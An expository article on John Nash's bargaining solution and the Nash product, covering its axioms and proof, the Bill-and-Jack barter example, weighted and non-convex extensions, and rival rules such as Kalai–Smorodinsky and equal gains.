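# Nash's Bargaining Solution and the Nash Welfare Function

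## Two people, a set of possible deals and the product of their gains

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement out of the many that two people could both accept. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, where a person's gain is how much better off they are with the agreement than without one. The American mathematician John Nash proposed the rule in 1950. Other researchers later extended the product to any number of people and used it as a standard for dividing things fairly.

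The old question is which deal two parties who need each other will make. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave as examples a single seller facing a single buyer, two states that trade, and an employer facing a union. Both sides do better with a deal than without one, but many deals would achieve this, and the two sides prefer different ones. Edgeworth (1881) wrote in *Mathematical Psychics*, "Contract without competition is indeterminate". He took two traders and traced what he called the contract-curve, the settlements from which no change would benefit both. Self-interest leads the traders to the curve but doesn't determine which point on it they choose. Edgeworth thought that this required either competition from other traders or some ethical motive. According to HET Website's *Determinacy Restored*, he favored an arbitrator who would pick the settlement with the greatest total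 utility.

Binmore's encyclopedia article *Nash, John Forbes, Jr* illustrates the state of bargaining theory in the 1940s with a game called Divide-the-Dollar, in which two players get a dollar if and only if they agree how to split it. Economists still felt unable to predict any particular split without psychological information about the players' negotiating skills. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with a 1944 book, took the same view. They held that a rational bargain wastes nothing and leaves neither player worse off than disagreement would. Every split of the dollar meets both conditions.

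In the autobiographical note *John F. Nash Jr*, Nash traced the idea to an elective course in international economics that he took as an undergraduate at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, add that he wrote the first version of his paper without knowing that game theory existed. They also see the paper's example, in which two people haggle over a bat, a ball, a toy and a knife, as evidence that a teenager wrote it. Neither his colleagues nor the journal's editor could persuade Nash to change the example.

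### Utility, lotteries and the feasible set

Nash assumed two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill and know each other's tastes. He expressed those tastes as numbers using a method from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, which measures the strength of a person's preferences by the gambles that person would accept.

Nash's illustration has a Mr Smith who may receive a Buick or a Cadillac. Suppose Smith prefers the Cadillac to the Buick and the Buick to nothing. Write 0 for nothing and 1 for the Cadillac. Now look for the probability at which Smith is indifferent between the Buick for certain and a lottery that yields either the Cadillac or nothing. If Smith is indifferent when the chance of the Cadillac is 0.7, then the Buick has a utility of 0.7. The method works for anyone whose preferences are orderly enough: the person can rank any two prospects, the rankings are transitive,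 a point of indifference like Smith's always exists, and replacing a prize by an equally good one makes a lottery neither better nor worse. For such a person the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

The choice of 0 and 1 was a convenience. Any scale au + b with a > 0 describes Smith's preferences equally well. Binmore compares this to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which describe the same temperatures. On every such scale, the Buick lies seven tenths of the way from nothing to the Cadillac. But the method does not link Smith's scale to anyone else's, so if one person gains 12 units from a deal and another gains 5, the first does not necessarily benefit more. Much of what follows depends on this.

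Each possible agreement now gives a pair of utilities, one for each person, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. These points form the feasible set. Nash assumed that the set is bounded and includes its edges, so that a best point exists, and that it is convex, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lotteries justify the assumption of convexity. Suppose the two people are bargaining over one indivisible object, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to the first person yields the point (1, 0), and giving it to the second yields (0, 1). Tossing a fair coin for it yields (½, ½), halfway between, and a biased coin can yield any other point on the line. As Nash remarked, a fair bargain may therefore be an agreement to let chance decide, after which only one person has gained anything.

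The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is the point in the set that consists of the utilities the two people get if they reach no agreement. In the 1950 paper, neither person can help or harm the other without the other's consent, so d is the status quo, and Nash set it at zero for both. In 1953 he dealt with people who can threaten each other, which makes the disagreement point depend on their strategies. A person's gain is u − d. An agreement is Pareto optimal if no other feasible agreement makes one person better off without making the other worse off. Edgeworth's contract-curve consists of such agreements, and on the plane they form the upper right-hand edge of the feasible set.

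### The formula

Among the feasible points that leave neither person below the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

For n people whose unanimous consent an agreement requires, the expression becomes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) ⋯ (uₙ − dₙ)

Nash laid down four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them. The next section follows his argument. The arbitrary zero and unit of each person's utility scale do not affect which deal the product selects. If one person's scale changes from u to au + b, the b cancels because it enters both the agreement and the disagreement point, and the a multiplies every product by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. A sum of utilities lacks this property, since doubling one person's numbers gives that person twice the weight.

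Two other expressions select the same point. One is the geometric mean of the gains, which is the nth root of their product. The other is the sum of their logarithms:

log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂) + ⋯ + log(uₙ − dₙ)

When all the gains are positive, their product, their geometric mean and the sum of their logarithms rank agreements in the same order, because a larger product has a larger root and a larger logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The logarithm is undefined when somebody's gain is zero. This doesn't matter if some feasible agreement gives everyone a positive gain, because an agreement that gives somebody no gain has a product of zero, which is then not the largest. The geometric mean is in the same kind of units as the gains themselves. The sum of logarithms makes small changes easy to judge, because a small change raises the product exactly when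 the percentage increases in people's gains add up to more than the percentage decreases.

Convexity ensures that only one point has the highest product. Suppose two different points, with gains (a, b) and (a′, b′), tied at the highest product P. The point halfway between them is feasible too, and its product is (a + a′)(b + b′)/4, or (2P + ab′ + a′b)/4. The numbers ab′ and a′b multiply to P², and two different positive numbers whose product is P² add up to more than 2P. So the halfway point has a product above P, which contradicts the assumption that P was the highest.

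In Divide-the-Dollar, the product is largest at fifty cents each if both players value money in the same way. Binmore notes that if one player fears risk more than the other, that player gets less. Suppose the first player cares only about the average payout and the second player's utility is the square root of the money received, so that the second player values a fair coin toss for the dollar the same as a certain 25 cents. The product x·√(1 − x) is then largest when the first player's share x is two thirds. Fear of risk lowers the second player's share even though the dollar is certain, because the curvature of utility is the only information in the theory about how much each person wants the next cent.

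The solution also depends on the disagreement point. Felix Fischer's lecture notes *Bargaining* give an example in which the first player can secure 15/7 without cooperation and the second can secure 2. The relevant edge of the feasible set runs from (3, 4) to (5, 2), where u₁ + u₂ = 7. The product (u₁ − 15/7)(5 − u₁) is largest at u₁ = 25/7, which leaves 24/7 for the second player and gives each a gain of 10/7. If the first player could secure only 0, the solution would be the corner (3, 4), so the stronger fallback raises the first player's payoff from 3 to about 3.57 even though the possible deals are the same.

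### Bill and Jack

Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Nash assumed additive utilities, so a bundle's utility is the sum of its items' utilities. The table below lists his numbers, sorted by how much more an item is worth to Bill than to Jack on their respective scales.

| Item | Owner before | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Bill's utility ÷ Jack's | Owner after |
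|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 10 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 4 | Bill |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 4 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 3 | Bill |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 2 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | Jack |

If they don't trade, Bill keeps goods he values at 12 and Jack keeps goods he values at 6. This is the disagreement point. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up goods he values at 8 for goods he values at 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up goods he values at 4 for goods he values at 9, a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60.

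To check that nothing beats 60, start with the two items nearest the dividing line. Suppose Jack keeps a fraction t of the knife, or, since half a knife is of little use, keeps the whole knife with probability t. Bill loses 6t and Jack gains 2t, and the product becomes

(12 − 6t)(5 + 2t) = 60 − 6t − 12t²

which is below 60 for every positive t. Suppose instead that Bill keeps a fraction t of the ball. Then

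(12 + 2t)(5 − t) = 60 − 2t − 2t²

which is again below 60. The other items follow from the rule about percentages. Moving a small piece of an item from Jack to Bill raises the product only if the item's value to Bill, divided by 12, exceeds its value to Jack, divided by 5. That happens when the ratio in the table is above 12/5, or 2.4. Bill ends up with every item above 2.4 and Jack with every item below it, so no small change helps. And since the feasible set is convex, a point that no small change can improve is the best point in the whole set, lotteries included.

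Helmedag (2018), in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*, argues that Nash's trade is inefficient. Bill's five goods and Jack's four allow 465 different swaps. In Nash's, Bill gives the ball, which he values at 2, to Jack, who values it at 1. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. The product of their gains would be lower, at 56, but the sum would be 18, against 17 for Nash's trade.

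The conclusion depends on a common unit for the two people's utilities, which Nash's theory does not provide. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by three leaves his preferences unchanged, but Nash's trade then gives 12 and 15, a sum of 27, while the rival gives 14 and 12, a sum of 26. Nash's trade now has the larger sum, and it still has the larger product, 180 against 168. Helmedag infers a common unit because Nash adds utilities in his proof, but Nash does so only after rescaling each person's utility separately. Helmedag also calls Nash's trade "Pareto-inferior", but it is not so in the usual sense of the term, because letting Bill keep the ball makes Jack worse off.

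Helmedag's other complaint is harder to dismiss. Suppose the two trade one item at a time, and only when both benefit. They swap the book for the knife, the whip for the pen and the bat for the toy, then stop with gains of 14 and 4. Jack never gets the ball, because he has no item that he values less than the ball. To reach Nash's solution, the two must bargain over whole bundles, and the 1950 paper doesn't explain how they would do it.

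### The same trade with money

The ball goes to Jack only because Bill has no better way to compensate him. Nash therefore considered a second case, in which the two can also use money and the sums are small enough that each extra dollar is worth about as much to its owner as the last. One can then measure each person's utility in dollars, which gives the two scales the common unit they lacked.

If the numbers in the table are dollars, each good should now go to whoever values it more, because a payment can divide the gains. Bill trades the book for the pen, toy and knife, which leaves him 18 dollars better off and Jack no better off. Any payment from Bill to Jack moves the same amount of gain from one to the other, so the possible gains form a triangle with equal sides along the two axes, bounded by u₁ + u₂ = 18. The product u₁(18 − u₁) is largest at u₁ = 9, so Bill pays Jack 9 dollars and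 each gains 9. The product rises from 60 without money to 81. Helmedag shows that prices halfway between the two valuations lead to the same result: 5.50 for the pen, 2.50 for the toy, 4 for the knife and 3 for the book, for a net payment of 9.

Helmedag presents this as a case for money, and the pair's total gain does rise, from 17 to 18. But Jack's gain rises from 5 to 9 while Bill's falls from 12 to 9, so the new options leave Bill worse off.

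The case also raises a question that the older debate had left open. The English economist Alfred Marshall had argued in 1890 that barter has a determinate result when an extra unit of money is always worth the same to both traders, which is also Nash's condition. According to HET Website, Edgeworth replied that this condition determines how much of the good changes hands but not how much money the buyer pays. For Bill and Jack, any payment between 0 and 18 dollars would leave both at least as well off as no deal. Nash's rule selects one payment by treating two equally skilled bargainers alike.

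## Nash's four axioms and why they force the product

Nash's four conditions apply to a rule that selects one feasible point in every bargaining problem. For a problem with feasible set S and disagreement point d, the rule selects the point f(S, d). This notation assumes that two negotiations with the same S and d get the same answer, even if one is about tariffs and the other about a used car. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that some critics object to this assumption.

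Kıbrıs also distinguishes between reading a rule as a prediction of what bargainers will do and reading it as advice an arbitrator could give them. Nash's reasons for his conditions mostly concern what two rational people would do, so someone who wants to use the rule for arbitration has to find other reasons for them.

### The axioms

Pareto optimality rules out waste by requiring that f(S, d) ≠ x whenever S contains a point y with y₁ > x₁ and y₂ > x₂. Nash justifies this by saying that each person wants as much utility as possible from the final bargain. His condition excludes only points that both people could improve on, so it is slightly weaker than the usual definition, but it is enough for the proof.

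Symmetry requires the solution to give the two people equal utilities when they are in identical positions. Formally, if d₁ = d₂ and (b, a) is feasible whenever (a, b) is, then f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d). Nash based this on his assumption that the two have equal bargaining skill. If their options and fallbacks are also the same, nothing in the model could explain why one of them does better.

Scale invariance means that a change in the units or zero of a person's utility does not change the deal. If aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ replaces uᵢ, with aᵢ > 0, and turns S and d into S′ and d′, then

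fᵢ(S′, d′) = aᵢ fᵢ(S, d) + bᵢ

Nash did not list invariance to the zero and unit of each person's utility as a separate assumption. He took it to follow from the meaning of utility, since the lottery method does not fix either one. Roth (1977) stated it as a separate condition in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*.

In an example from Kıbrıs, these three axioms are enough to determine the outcome. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union while it prepares to join. Both get a utility of 0 if they fail to agree. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, the problem is symmetric, and the only outcome that is both equal and Pareto optimal is t = ½. Doubling the Union's utility to 2(1 − t) makes the feasible set asymmetric, but scale invariance requires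 the same tariff. The same reasoning works whenever the possible gains form a triangle, because a change of units can make any such triangle symmetric. The game theorist Walter Trockel points out that several rival solutions agree with Nash's on problems of this kind. They differ from it only in the fourth axiom, which extends the solution to feasible sets of other shapes.

Nash's fourth axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If S is part of a larger set T with the same disagreement point, and f(T, d) lies in S, then

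f(S, d) = f(T, d)

Suppose two people who value money alike would split a dollar equally, and they then learn that neither may take more than 60 cents. The equal split is still available, so they should still choose it. Nash defended the axiom by imagining a preliminary agreement. If two rational people would regard f(T, d) as the fair bargain when they can choose any bargain in T, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue any bargain outside S, since the promise still allows f(T, d). Once they have promised, they are choosing only from S, and the fair bargain is the same.

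Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the name "contraction independence" because the usual name presupposes that the discarded options were irrelevant. Nash expressed misgivings about the axiom in 1953. The next section covers the objections to it.

### The proof

The product rule satisfies all four axioms. If both people's gains can rise, the product can rise too, so the point with the highest product is Pareto optimal. If S is symmetric and the product is highest at (a, b), it is equally high at (b, a). A convex set has only one such point, so a = b. The rule is scale invariant for the reason given earlier. The point with the highest product in T also has the highest product in any subset of T that contains it.

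It is harder to prove that no other rule satisfies the four axioms. Nash's argument starts from the point x where the product of the two people's gains is highest. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gains at x, both positive.

1. Rescale the utilities. Replace each uᵢ by (uᵢ − dᵢ)/gᵢ, which moves the disagreement point to (0, 0) and x to (1, 1). The highest product is now 1. By scale invariance, if the rule selects (1, 1) in the rescaled problem, it selects x in the original one.

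2. Show that no feasible point has a sum above 2. Suppose some point (p, q) did. Because S is convex, it contains the whole line from (1, 1) to (p, q). At a fraction t of the way along this line the product is (1 + t(p − 1))(1 + t(q − 1)), which equals 1 + t(p + q − 2) + t²(p − 1)(q − 1). The number p + q − 2 is positive, and when t is small enough the term with t outweighs the term with t². The product then exceeds 1, which is impossible because 1 is the highest product.

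3. Enclose S in a symmetric set. All of S lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and S is bounded. So a large enough square T, with one side on that line and its centre on the diagonal u₁ = u₂, contains all of S.

4. Find the choice in T. Symmetry requires a point on the diagonal, and Pareto optimality requires the outermost one. That point is (1, 1).

5. Return to S. The point (1, 1) belongs to S, and S is part of T, so independence of irrelevant alternatives gives (1, 1) as the choice in S too. Reversing the change of scale turns it back into x.

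In Nash's example, the product of the gains is highest when Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the rescaling divides Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5. If Bill keeps the ball, the gains are 14 and 4, and the rescaled sum is 14/12 + 4/5, or about 1.97. If Jack keeps the knife, the gains are 6 and 7, and the rescaled sum is 1.9. Both sums are below 2, the maximum possible after rescaling.

The larger set T describes an imaginary situation where Bill and Jack can transfer gains to each other at a fixed rate, 12 of Bill's units for 5 of Jack's. It contains outcomes they cannot actually reach, such as a gain of 24 for Bill and none for Jack. Symmetry, Pareto optimality and scale invariance determine the fair outcome only in this imaginary situation. Independence then implies that the same outcome is fair in the real one, so the theorem is only as convincing as the claim that the unreachable outcomes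 don't affect which outcome is fair.

### Bargaining weights

Suppose now that the two people may differ in bargaining skill, so symmetry no longer applies, but the other three axioms still hold and both people must gain something. Consider first a standard problem in which they divide one unit of utility, so that u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and d = (0, 0). Pareto optimality puts the outcome somewhere on the line u₁ + u₂ = 1, at a point (α, 1 − α). This one number settles every other problem. As Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved, the rule always selects the point that maximises

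(u₁ − d₁)^α · (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α)

The exponents are the bargaining weights. The only change to Nash's proof is that the best point is moved to (α, 1 − α) instead of (1, 1). At that point the curve of equal weighted products is tangent to the line u₁ + u₂ = 1, and because S is convex, all of it lies on or below that line. The rule selects (α, 1 − α) in the standard problem, so by independence it selects the same point in S. When α = ½, this is Nash's original rule.

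If Bill's weight is ⅔ and Jack's is ⅓, Bill keeps the ball. Exponents of 2 and 1 are in the same ratio, so they rank the trades the same way and make the arithmetic easier. Nash's original trade scores 12² × 5 = 720, while the trade in which Bill keeps the ball scores 14² × 4 = 784. When they can use money and have 18 dollars of gain to share, the same weights give Bill 12 dollars and Jack 6.

Kalai also showed that the weighted solutions are exactly those that arise from the symmetric solution when players are replicated. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, explains that a player with a weight of 2 counts as two copies of the same player. If two Bills who always receive the same utility bargain with one Jack, the ordinary product of the three gains is u₁ · u₁ · u₂, or u₁²u₂, where u₁ is each Bill's gain and u₂ is Jack's. Unequal weights can therefore reflect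 the number of identical people a negotiator represents rather than a difference in skill.

A few years before Kalai's paper, Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's theory to bargainers who lack some information, and used axioms to derive a weighted Nash product. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, point out that neither paper determines α. The axioms narrow the solution to the family of weighted products but don't fix the weights, which have to come from elsewhere, such as the two sides' impatience in the models of alternating offers described later. Economists who study job search use the weighted solution heavily to model how firms and workers set wages.

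Anbarci and Sun propose an axiom that fixes the weights. It requires the solution to give each person at least the average utility they would get from a lottery in which the first person dictates the deal with probability α and the second with probability 1 − α. Whoever dictates must leave the other no worse off than disagreement would. The only solution that satisfies both this axiom and independence of irrelevant alternatives maximizes the weighted product with weights α and 1 − α. Pareto optimality and scale invariance need not be assumed separately.

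Hervé Moulin had already shown this for α = ½ in 1983, and the example of Bill and Jack illustrates it. Bill can gain at most 18 without making Jack worse off, and Jack, with a lottery for the box, can gain at most 8.5 without making Bill worse off. A coin toss over who dictates therefore gives average gains of 9 and 4.25. Nash's trade, which gives 12 and 5, is better for both, but so are some other deals, so the new axiom alone does not select Nash's point in this problem. It does select that point in the right triangle with corners (0, 0), (24, 0) and (0, 10), where the coin toss gives exactly 12 and 5 and no feasible deal is better for both. That triangle contains every deal open to Bill and Jack that leaves neither worse off, so by independence Nash's point is also the solution to their problem.

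### Efficiency without assuming it

Pareto optimality assumes that two people with opposed interests will find and accept a deal that wastes nothing. Strikes and failed negotiations give some reason to doubt this, even though it looks like the safest of the axioms. Roth showed that the theorem still holds if Pareto optimality is replaced with strict individual rationality, which requires that both people gain something from the solution. This condition concerns what each person will accept, and on its own it permits a great deal of waste.

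Roth's argument uses scale invariance and independence to show that any waste leads to a contradiction. Suppose two people who value money alike have a dollar to divide, and a rule gives each of them 40 cents and throws away 20. Now suppose they have only 80 cents. They can still get 40 cents each, and every division of 80 cents was also possible with a dollar if they could throw money away, so independence requires the rule to select 40 cents each again. But the smaller problem is the larger one with every payoff multiplied by 0.8, so scale invariance requires the rule to give each person 0.8 × 40, or 32 cents, which contradicts the 40 cents required by independence.

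The general proof has the same form. Roth first adds to S every point that gives both people non-negative gains no larger than those at some point already in S. This doesn't change the Pareto optimal points. Suppose the rule selects z from the enlarged set, while another point t gives at least as much to both people and more to one of them. Shrinking the enlarged set by the factors z₁/t₁ and z₂/t₂ moves t to z, so the shrunken set contains z. It also lies inside the enlarged set, so independence requires the rule to select z again. But scale invariance requires it to select a point that gives at least one person strictly less than z does. This contradiction shows that z is Pareto optimal. It is therefore in S, and by independence the rule selects it from S too. Nash's original theorem then completes the proof.

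The requirement that both people gain is essential to this argument. A rule that always selects the disagreement point satisfies symmetry, scale invariance and independence, but gives neither person any gain. Roth noted that the theorem still holds if one allows zero gains but excludes this rule. Someone who believes that bargainers often waste part of what they could share must therefore reject at least one of the other three axioms as well as Pareto optimality, unless the bargainers never gain anything.

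### Giving up scale invariance or independence

The remaining two axioms separate Nash's rule from its main rivals. Mariotti notes in *Fair Bargains* that a rule that equalises the two people's gains satisfies independence but not scale invariance, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain, satisfies scale invariance but not independence. The next section compares these rules.

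A different axiom can also replace independence and still lead to the product. Mariotti uses a principle associated with the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen, which disregards who receives which payoff. Under this principle, one outcome dominates another if it gives both people more, either as it stands or after they swap payoffs. Mariotti proved that Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies scale invariance and never selects a dominated outcome.

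To see why, suppose an arbitrator prefers Bill and Jack's trade with gains of 14 and 4 to Nash's trade with gains of 12 and 5. If Jack's numbers are multiplied by 2.9, the arbitrator's trade gives 14 and 11.6, while Nash's gives 12 and 14.5. Exchanging the payoffs in Nash's trade gives 14.5 and 12, which is better for both than the arbitrator's trade. Scale invariance requires the arbitrator to choose the same trade whatever the units, so that choice violates the principle if 2.9 is the true rate of comparison. Any outcome with a lower product than Nash's violates the principle in this way under some choice of units. Nash's outcome never does, because exchanging two payoffs does not change their product.

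Unlike Nash's argument, this one requires that comparisons of utility between people make sense, even if nobody can carry them out. But it gives an arbitrator a reason based on fairness to choose the product, which Nash's story about a preliminary agreement does not.

### More than two people

The axioms and the proof extend directly to n people if every agreement needs everyone's consent. Symmetry then means that renumbering the people makes no difference. As before, one moves the point with the largest product to (1, 1, …, 1), shows that no feasible point has a sum above n, and encloses the feasible set in a symmetric one. In Vazirani's statement of the theorem, the solution maximises the product of all n gains. If the people have weights wᵢ, it maximises the product of (uᵢ − dᵢ)^wᵢ. Roth's result also holds for any number of people.

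With three or more people, though, two of them may be able to make a deal without the third. A feasible set and one disagreement point cannot describe this, because they allow only agreement among everybody or no agreement. *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* reviews theories that let each smaller group have its own possible deals. John Harsanyi, Lloyd Shapley and others designed such theories to match Nash's solution for two people, but axioms for them came only in the 1980s. The theories rest on different axioms, so Nash's theorem does not single out one answer when subgroups can act alone.

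### Feasible sets that are not convex

The proof uses convexity to rule out both ties and sums above 2, and convexity depends on lotteries. But people may refuse to let chance decide, or the loser may refuse to accept the result. Suppose two people can have a deal worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second, the reverse deal, or no deal, and they will not toss a coin. The problem is symmetric, so the symmetry axiom requires an equal outcome, but the only equal outcome is no deal, which Pareto optimality excludes. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) concludes that the symmetry axiom has to be weakened once non-convex sets are allowed.

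One remedy is to let the rule select more than one point. In this example it would select both deals, each with a product of 2. Independence then becomes the requirement that if some of the points selected from T are still available in S, the rule must select exactly those points from S. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) traces this condition to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Mariotti reports that on non-convex sets where people can always accept less, no rule that selects a single point satisfies Nash's axioms. The rule that selects every point with the highest product is the only one that satisfies the many-valued versions of the axioms.

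Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, asked how far convexity can be relaxed while keeping the solution unique. They plot the logarithms of the gains, which turns the weighted product into a weighted sum. The solution is unique for all weights exactly when the resulting set is convex and its upper edge has no straight downward-sloping stretch. Some non-convex sets of gains meet this condition. For two people, and under mild conditions on the feasible set, the problems that meet it are the most general ones on which the axioms without symmetry still give one solution for each pair of weights.

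Their main application is to two firms that sell the same good at different costs and cannot pay each other. In their example, demand at price p is 20 − p, and each unit costs the first firm nothing and the second firm 10. Alone in the market, the first firm could earn 100 and the second 25. For the second firm to share in the profit, it must produce some of the output at its higher cost, so each extra unit of profit it earns lowers the first firm's profit by more than one unit. The feasible set is not convex, but it passes the test. If both firms earn nothing without a deal, the product of their profits is highest when the first earns about 42.4 and the second about 11.9.

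Qin and colleagues compare the product with a solution that John Conley and Simon Wilkie proposed in 1996. That solution starts from Nash's solution as if lotteries were available, which here is a coin toss for the whole market, with average profits of 50 and 12.5. It then reduces both profits in the same proportion until they are feasible without a lottery, at about 44.8 and 11.2. The less efficient firm does better under the product with equal weights. Conley and Wilkie's outcome also depends on lotteries that the firms cannot use, whereas the product compares only deals they can make.

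## Other solutions and the case against Nash's axioms

The main rivals to Nash's solution keep most of his axioms and drop one. To see how much this changes the outcome, suppose two people can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. The first person's utility is the number of dollars they receive, and the second person's is the square root of the number of dollars they receive. Nash's rule gives the first person 66.7 dollars, or two thirds of the total, as in the earlier one-dollar example. Under the rival rules, the first person's share ranges from less than 10 dollars to 75 dollars.

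### Three rivals

Two of the rival solutions depend on each person's best hope, the largest gain that person could make without leaving the other worse off than if they failed to agree. Here the best hopes are 100 for the first person and 10 (the square root of 100) for the second.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both people the same fraction of the highest utility each could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If the first person gets x dollars, the fractions are x/100 and √(100 − x)/10. Both fractions equal 61.8 percent when x = 61.8.

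Relative utilitarianism maximizes the sum of the two fractions. This is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the two people's utilities after rescaling each to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at the best hope. The sum is highest at x = 75, where it is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. At that point, giving the first person another dollar would add 0.01 to the first person's fraction and take 0.01 from the second's.

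The equal-gains rule, which Kıbrıs calls egalitarian, makes the two gains themselves equal and as large as possible. In this example the first person gets 9.51 dollars, because the second person's utility from the other 90.49 dollars is their square root, which is also 9.51. If both people count their money in cents instead, their preferences stay the same, but the first person's utility becomes 100 times as large and the second's only 10 times as large, so the first person's share falls to about 1 dollar.

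The table also shows the results when the first person may take at most 80 dollars, which is more than any rule gave that person without the limit.

| Rule | What it selects | First person's share | Share with an 80-dollar cap | Axiom of Nash's that it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 66.7 | 66.7 | None |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Largest equal fraction of best hopes | 61.8 | 54.2 | Independence |
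| Relative utilitarian | Largest sum of fractions of best hopes | 75.0 | 80.0 | Independence |
| Equal gains, in dollars | Largest equal gain | 9.5 | 9.5 | Scale invariance |

The cap changes the outcome in opposite directions under the two rules that use best hopes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the first person less, because that person's best hope is now smaller. Relative utilitarianism gives the first person more, because each dollar they receive is now a larger fraction of their best hope and so adds more to the sum.

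### The monotonicity objection

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's axioms of Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence with individual monotonicity. They showed that these four axioms also lead to a single solution. Individual monotonicity requires that a person not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the most the other person could get stays the same.

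Nash's rule violates this condition. Take a feasible set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and a disagreement point of (0, 0). The product is largest at (0.75, 0.75). Now expand the set so that its corners are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Both best hopes are still 1. For any utility of the first person, the second person can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. For example, when the first person gets 0.75, the most the second can get rises from 0.75 to 0.775. But Nash's rule now selects (1, 0.7), so the second person drops from 0.75 to 0.7 even though their options have improved.

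This happens because the second person can now raise the first person's utility while giving up little. Moving from (0.75, 0.775) to (1, 0.7) raises the first person's utility by a third and lowers the second person's by less than a tenth, so the product rises. In the smaller set, the second person would have had to give up everything to let the first reach 1. People who think a fair bargain should weigh proportional gains against proportional losses will accept the result, but those who think better options should never hurt the person who has them will not. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both people 0.75 in the smaller set and 0.769 in the larger one.

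The proof that only this rule meets the four axioms uses a symmetric set inside the feasible set, whereas Nash used one that enclosed it. The utilities are first rescaled so that both best hopes are 1 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky point is (k, k). The smaller set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (k, k). It is symmetric, so the choice from it is (k, k). The full feasible set contains it and has the same best hopes, so by monotonicity neither person may get less than k. Neither can get more, because (k, k) is Pareto optimal.

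The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also leave a person worse off when the feasible set grows, if the growth raises the other person's best hope. Suppose two people who value money alike divide a dollar and one of them may take at most 60 cents. Their best hopes are in the ratio 60 to 100, so the rule gives them 37.5 and 62.5 cents. If the cap is lifted, each gets 50 cents, and the person who never had a cap loses 12.5 cents. Equal gains avoids all such losses. Kıbrıs gives a proof that it is the only rule that does so while satisfying symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality, and invariance to the zero of each utility scale. But to use it, someone has to decide how many of one person's units of utility equal one of the other's.

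### What speaks for independence

In the capped-dollar example, the splits 50–50 and 37.5–62.5 are both possible with or without the cap. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects 50–50 without the cap and 37.5–62.5 with it, so no fixed ranking of outcomes can explain its choices. More generally, *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* shows that an efficient, continuous rule that may select several outcomes satisfies independence exactly when it always selects the top outcomes of one fixed ranking. An arbitrator who wants to rank deals regardless of what else was on offer therefore needs the independence axiom.

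Rules that violate independence of irrelevant alternatives also give people a reason to add outcomes to the agenda that nobody would ever agree to. For example, the person limited to 60 cents would gain 12.5 cents by getting "I take the whole dollar" accepted as a possible outcome.

Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining*, give an example that shows both the appeal of the independence axiom and the doubt about it. A diner who has chosen steak over roast beef learns that there is also shrimp. The diner might switch to shrimp, but it would be odd to switch to roast beef. Suppose instead that two diners get a discount only if they order the same dish. One likes steak best, then roast beef, then shrimp, and the other has the reverse order. With only steak and roast beef available, they might well settle on steak. Once shrimp is available, roast beef looks like the natural compromise. A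 defender of the axiom can answer that the diners have learned nothing new about how much either of them likes steak or roast beef. A critic can reply that the second diner is now giving up a first choice too, and can ask for something in return. They disagree about whether an option that nobody will choose can support a claim to a better deal.

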